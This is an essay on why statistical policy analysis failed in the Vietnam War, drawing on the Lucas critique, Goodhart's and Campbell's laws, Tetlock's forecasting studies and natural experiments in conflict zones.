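A bridge does not change its strength because an engineer has published a formula for it. People do change their behavior when a government acts on what it has learned about them. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), worked out what this meant for the large statistical models that governments used to plan their economies. In simplified form, the models had this structure:

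next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Economists used past data to estimate numbers that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income they spend. They then calculated the effect of a different policy with those numbers unchanged. Lucas objected that the numbers come from people's own decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the numbers too.

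Lucas's best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and employers expect the inflation, they build it into wages, and the benefit disappears. Lucas concluded that simulations based on such past patterns could provide "no useful information as to the actual consequences" of a new policy. He agreed that the same models made good short-term forecasts, because forecasters kept adjusting their equations when recent predictions missed. That works well as long as policy stays roughly the same.

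The 1967 troop calculation was weak because its result depended on how Hanoi would respond. Enthoven's staff projected that each additional thousand Americans would increase enemy losses by about 2.5 men a week. If Hanoi responded to each additional thousand by sending three more men south every week, enemy forces would grow faster than before. Analysts could not reliably predict the response from earlier infiltration figures, since Hanoi might respond differently to an army of 670,000 than it had to one of 300,000.

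Economists replied to Lucas by including people's responses to policy in their models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses two existing models of the American economy to simulate different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations respond. Kott and Skarin describe a similar approach to insurgents in Iraq by Iyengar and Monten, who assumed that the insurgents timed their attacks to increase American opposition to the war. If so, attacks should rise after American news media report a jump in antiwar feeling, and rise most where Iraqis could easily follow American news. The attack records fit the prediction.

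The reply works only if the analyst knows what the opponent wants. Someone who assumed that Hanoi weighed its losses as Washington would have could solve the equations correctly and still be wrong about the war. In their textbook, Quade and Boucher mention another option, choosing a policy that works whatever the enemy does, but they warn that preparing for everything can be very expensive and can provoke the enemy into a larger response.

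### Measures that become targets

In the 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was usually worst for the measure the bank had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed this out at a conference in Sydney that year. His wording, given in his short account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), was that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had meant it as a throwaway joke based on a few observations, and was surprised when people took it seriously.

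Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is somewhat more general, because the authorities also change their behavior. Once they set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may do nothing when they notice someone manipulating the figures. Senior commanders in Vietnam did this when they accepted improbable body counts from officers whose careers depended on the counts.

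The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a harsher conclusion at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. The distortion of the work is often worse than the corruption of the number. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that superiors judged some American police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these men were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The statistics became false, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes went free sooner.

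Campbell also used the body count as an example. He believed officials had introduced it as a reform, because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were enormous and nobody could check them, whereas soldiers could at least count the bodies left on a battlefield.

Officials in McNamara's Pentagon understood that people who are rewarded by a formula may work to beat it. Charles Hitch, the department's comptroller, compared the problem to yacht racing in a 1964 speech that Quade and Boucher's textbook quotes. Clubs use a formula to give each yacht a handicap, so that different boats can compete fairly. Serious competitors study the formula and build freakish yachts that nobody would want for any purpose except beating it. Hitch expected a contractor whose pay depended on a formula to do the same with a weapon, so he argued that the Pentagon should not buy weapons that way. A year later, the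 Pentagon was judging infantry officers by a much simpler formula.

The usual remedy for manipulated figures is to keep the people who measure apart from the people who benefit. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although election officials took far more precautions against fraud. For decades hardly anyone had gained or lost by the census figures, so few had bothered to falsify them. Another remedy is to hide the formula, as the government did with the likelihood tables behind the hamlet scores. The secrecy made it hard for advisers to aim for a particular grade, but it also kept them from pointing out that the tables were wrong.

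### Results that do not carry over

An honest and well-designed experiment shows what a policy did in one place. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that policymakers move too easily from "it worked there" to "it will work here". In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), written with Jeremy Hardie, she discusses a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell, but a similar project in Bangladesh did much less good. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mothers had less effect.

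Cartwright calls such conditions support factors. The lessons for mothers helped only where mothers controlled the food. This was already true in Tamil Nadu, so nobody there had to write it down as a condition. A larger experiment in Tamil Nadu would have produced a more exact figure, but the planners in Bangladesh would have learned nothing more about this condition from it.

South Vietnam borrowed the idea of strategic hamlets from Malaya, where the British had moved rural people into guarded villages. Kott and Skarin cite Malaya as evidence that insurgents lose strength when a government protects the population and separates them from it. But the guerrillas in Malaya came mainly from the Chinese minority, and many of the people the British moved were squatters with no title to their land. In South Vietnam, Diem's officials often moved peasants off land their families had farmed for generations,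 and some of the guerrillas they were fencing out were the peasants' relatives.

Officials can still learn from foreign experience if they follow Cartwright's argument and ask what else had to be true for the policy to work. They can often check the answer without another experiment. A visitor to a few Bangladeshi households could have found out who did the shopping. Rufus Phillips reported in May 1963 that soldiers were keeping villagers inside some of the strategic hamlets, which was good evidence that one support factor was missing.

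### Disputed goals

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom published *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, which compares two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, an official sets goals and then looks for the best means of reaching them. In the "branch" method, the official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the existing one and chooses goals and means together. According to *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah summary, a good policy under the root method is the most suitable means to the desired end, while under the branch method it is one that people can agree on, even if they want it for different reasons.

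Lindblom thought that officials mostly used the branch method and were right to do so, since they lacked the time and knowledge for the root method. Small steps also let them correct mistakes. In Vietnam, however, the steps were hard to reverse, as McNamara had conceded in 1965, so he learned something about the war from each increase but found it harder to act on what he had learned. South Vietnamese peasants also had no part in the agreement, which was only among Americans.

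In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at Berkeley, called social problems "wicked" because people cannot agree on what the problem is, let alone on when they have solved it. They argued that a policy cannot be correct or false in the way that a sum can, and that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" unless someone first imposes severe conditions. McNamara imposed such a condition on planning for the nuclear force when he fixed how much of the Soviet Union he wanted to be able to destroy.

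The goal of the Vietnam War was hard to define because it combined several aims, and no experiment can show how much weight each deserves. McNaughton gave 70 percent of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat and divided the rest between two other aims. A settlement that humiliated the United States but fully achieved the other two would score 30 out of 100 by his weights, and about 67 if all three counted equally.

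An analyst can still make this calculation for both people and show them where they differ. Often part of the disagreement is about facts. Ball and McNamara both wanted to protect America's reputation, but they disagreed about how badly a compromise would damage it. Evidence from earlier withdrawals could have helped them judge the damage. France, for example, had left Indochina in 1954 and Algeria in 1962 and was still a leading power in 1965.

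### RAND's account of its own limits

The people who invented systems analysis knew about most of these limits. In a chapter on pitfalls and limitations, Edward Quade, who co-edited the textbook, lists four that good work cannot remove. Analysis is always incomplete, because time runs out and some considerations, such as national prestige, are hard to measure. Its measures of success are approximate. Analysts have no satisfactory way to predict the future, so they have to prepare for a range of futures. And analysis falls short of science, because analysts can rarely check their models of war against a real war.

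Quade gives Vietnam as an example of the second limit. He writes that Americans had to follow the war's progress using "an avalanche of statistical measures", including incidents, defections, body counts and captured weapons, and that all were more or less unsatisfactory. He also warns analysts against measuring what a system can do, such as the sorties it flies or the tons of bombs it drops, instead of what it achieves.

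One analyst imagined a very good forecaster working before the Second World War who knew every weapon, how likely it was to kill, and how many people it would threaten. Using the methods of the 1960s, that forecaster would still have underestimated Soviet deaths by a factor of three or four. The error would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to fight, but little in a comparison of two similar aircraft, since it would affect both about equally.

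Quade and Boucher nevertheless claim in their preface that systems analysis produces better and more reliable results than any alternative. The main alternative was the judgment of experienced people, and at the time hardly anyone had measured how well such people predicted political events.

### Keeping score of judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing so in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, including academics, officials and journalists. Over nearly two decades they gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The expert divided 100 percent among them.

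Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade such answers. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The table shows three ways of answering a three-part question.

| Forecast | Score if the favored outcome happens | Score if another outcome happens |
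|---|---|---|
| One-third for each outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |

A forecaster who assigns 80 percent to the outcome they think most likely must be right about 57 percent of the time to beat someone who knows nothing and assigns one-third to each of three outcomes, while a forecaster who is always certain must be right two-thirds of the time.

On average, the forecasts of Tetlock's experts were little more accurate than random guesses. About 15 percent of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts forecast events in their own specialties no more accurately than well-read people from other fields did, and simple rules that projected recent trends forward beat both groups. The most accurate experts drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while those who explained everything by one large theory did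 worst, especially on long-range forecasts.

These results weaken the common argument that officials should have trusted experience instead of numbers in Vietnam. George Ball's judgment was excellent in 1965, but that is partly why people remember it. Westmoreland also had plenty of experience, so experience did not guarantee good judgment. Expertise may still be valuable, because Tetlock asked about things that were hard to foresee, and experts do much besides predict.

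IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find out whether forecasters could improve. Five university-based teams answered about 500 questions about events such as elections, treaties and border clashes, and updated their probabilities as news came in. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent, and teamwork also helped. The project grouped the top 2 percent of each year's forecasters into elite teams. According to Tetlock, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

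In 2026 the best AI systems did about as well as professional forecasters in a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with a team of ten professionals ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small that spring, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

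Forecasts like these could have helped Johnson. In July 1965 McNamara expected the main roads to be open by the end of the year. Forecasters in a tournament could have estimated the probability of that within days, and their estimates could have been scored in January. With a record of such scores, Johnson could also have judged how much to trust each adviser. Scoring would have penalized vagueness as well, since McNamara's "about even" odds of a stand-off would have scored 0.5 on a yes-or-no question whatever happened, the same as a coin flip.

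Most forecasting tournament questions, however, close within a year or so, and in Tetlock's earlier study accuracy had fallen toward chance by about five years out. Tournament forecasters also predict what will happen, while Johnson needed to know what would happen both if he sent the troops and if he did not, and only the forecast for the option he chose could be checked against events.

### Experiments in conflict zones

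Researchers need a comparison group to learn what a policy does, and they have found more of them in wars than one might expect. The useful comparison is between places that planners seriously considered bombing, where something close to chance decided which ones they hit. Dell and Querubin point out that bombing places at random would be impossible, unethical and uninformative. Air forces do not choose targets at random, and researchers would learn little about the effect of bombing a suspected base from the effect of bombing a random field.

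Dell and Querubin review a number of studies that look for such accidents or create them. The table gives some of the results.

| Place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Villages chosen at random for a large development program, and villages not chosen | Better security and attitudes toward the government, but only in regions that were already fairly secure |
| Liberia | Men offered farm training, supplies and counseling, and similar men who were not | Less participation in conflict |
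| Iraq | Areas with more and less improvement in public services | Less insurgent violence where services improved |
| Philippines | Towns just poor enough to qualify for aid, and towns that just missed | More violence where aid was due, apparently because insurgents tried to sabotage it |
| Chechnya | Villages that Russian artillery shelled, and similar villages it did not | Fewer insurgent attacks after shelling |
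| Vietnam | Districts nearer to and farther from the 17th parallel, which affected how heavily aircraft bombed them | No lasting effect of bombing on poverty |

The value of each study depends on how close its selection of places came to random. The Afghan program used a lottery. The Chechen study relies on the claim that Russian gunners, who were often drunk, fired at random intervals under a policy of harassing the countryside. If they tended to spare villages with strong guerrilla bands, the result could reflect that tendency rather than the effect of the shelling. Dell and Querubin also criticize an earlier study of Vietnam that used Viet Cong activity in the summer of 1969 to predict where bombs would fall that September. Places with many guerrillas in August would probably have had many in October even without the bombing, so that study could not separate the effect of the bombing from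 that of earlier guerrilla activity.

The results differ from place to place, as Cartwright would expect. In Afghanistan, insurgent violence tended to rise for weeks or months after foreign or government forces killed civilians, but the same research found no such pattern in Iraq. Aid reduced violence in one country and attracted it in another. Officials can't draw a general law of counterinsurgency from these results, but those planning an aid program can learn to ask whether the area is already secure and whether the insurgents have reason to wreck the project. McNamara's staff did not know to ask these questions in 1966.

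All of these studies measure policies that governments can apply to some places and not others, which they cannot do with a decision to enter or leave a war.

### Limits and mistakes

A simple random check could have exposed the false hamlet counts of 1963, so they had little to do with the limits of science. Officials in Long An listed 219 hamlets as complete, but at most 35 were working that December. An inspector who visited ten of the 219 at random would have expected to find one or two in working order, with only about one chance in a hundred of finding five or more. He would have needed an escort, a list and some way to keep the province chief from choosing the ten, but he would not have needed a theory of insurgency.

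Stockfisch (1976), in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, found the same neglect of simple checks throughout the Pentagon. The department spent $176 million on studies and analysis in fiscal year 1974, but few of its combat models had ever been tested against evidence. Stockfisch, an economist at RAND, compared this with the operations research of the Second World War, when scientists constantly checked their calculations against results. He reread the wartime work and found that scientists could often have done it in peacetime with field trials, although people usually explain the difference by saying that the war provided a laboratory.

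Quade describes how an unchecked number got into a RAND study of future bombers. The study found that the number of engines had a large effect on whether a bomber survived, but when the analysts asked the designers, they learned that the designers had never specified how many engines there would be. Someone had taken the number from the diagrams, where an artist had drawn engines because the aircraft looked wrong without them.

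Stockfisch did not think more testing would be enough. The armed services produced studies to win arguments over money, and each could find a model that favored its own weapons. He wanted the government to give each service a larger, fixed sum and let it decide how to spend the money, so that a service that deceived itself would suffer the consequences. This was close to the opposite of McNamara's approach with PPBS, and it would have revived the problem Enthoven and Rowen had described in 1961, that the services never compared their weapons with one another's.

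The table separates the two kinds of difficulty in the Vietnam cases. The last column lists what officials could have done with the methods of the time.

| Question | What no method could have supplied | What officials could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Were the strategic hamlets working? | A direct reading of villagers' loyalty | Sent outsiders to a random sample of hamlets |
| How many troops would be enough? | The losses at which Hanoi would give up | Given a range, and said in advance what result would make them stop |
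| How strong was the enemy? | An exact count of a secret militia | Published totals with and without the militia |
| Was the bombing of the North working? | North Vietnam's conduct if there had been no bombing | Predicted specific shortages for each new set of targets and looked for them |
| Which hamlets were secure? | A single true scale of security | Checked the scoring formula against independent surveys before planners used it |

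The fourth row describes roughly what happened with the oil strikes, and McNamara changed his mind within months. He didn't need a comparison case to do so, because the prediction was specific and the people who checked it did not work for the people who had made it.

Even well-run tests take time. In 1965, Johnson announced his decision seven weeks after Westmoreland requested troops, which was too soon for any field trial. To inform that decision, trials of different ways to protect villages would have had to start in 1962, when McNamara thought he was winning and saw little reason to run them.
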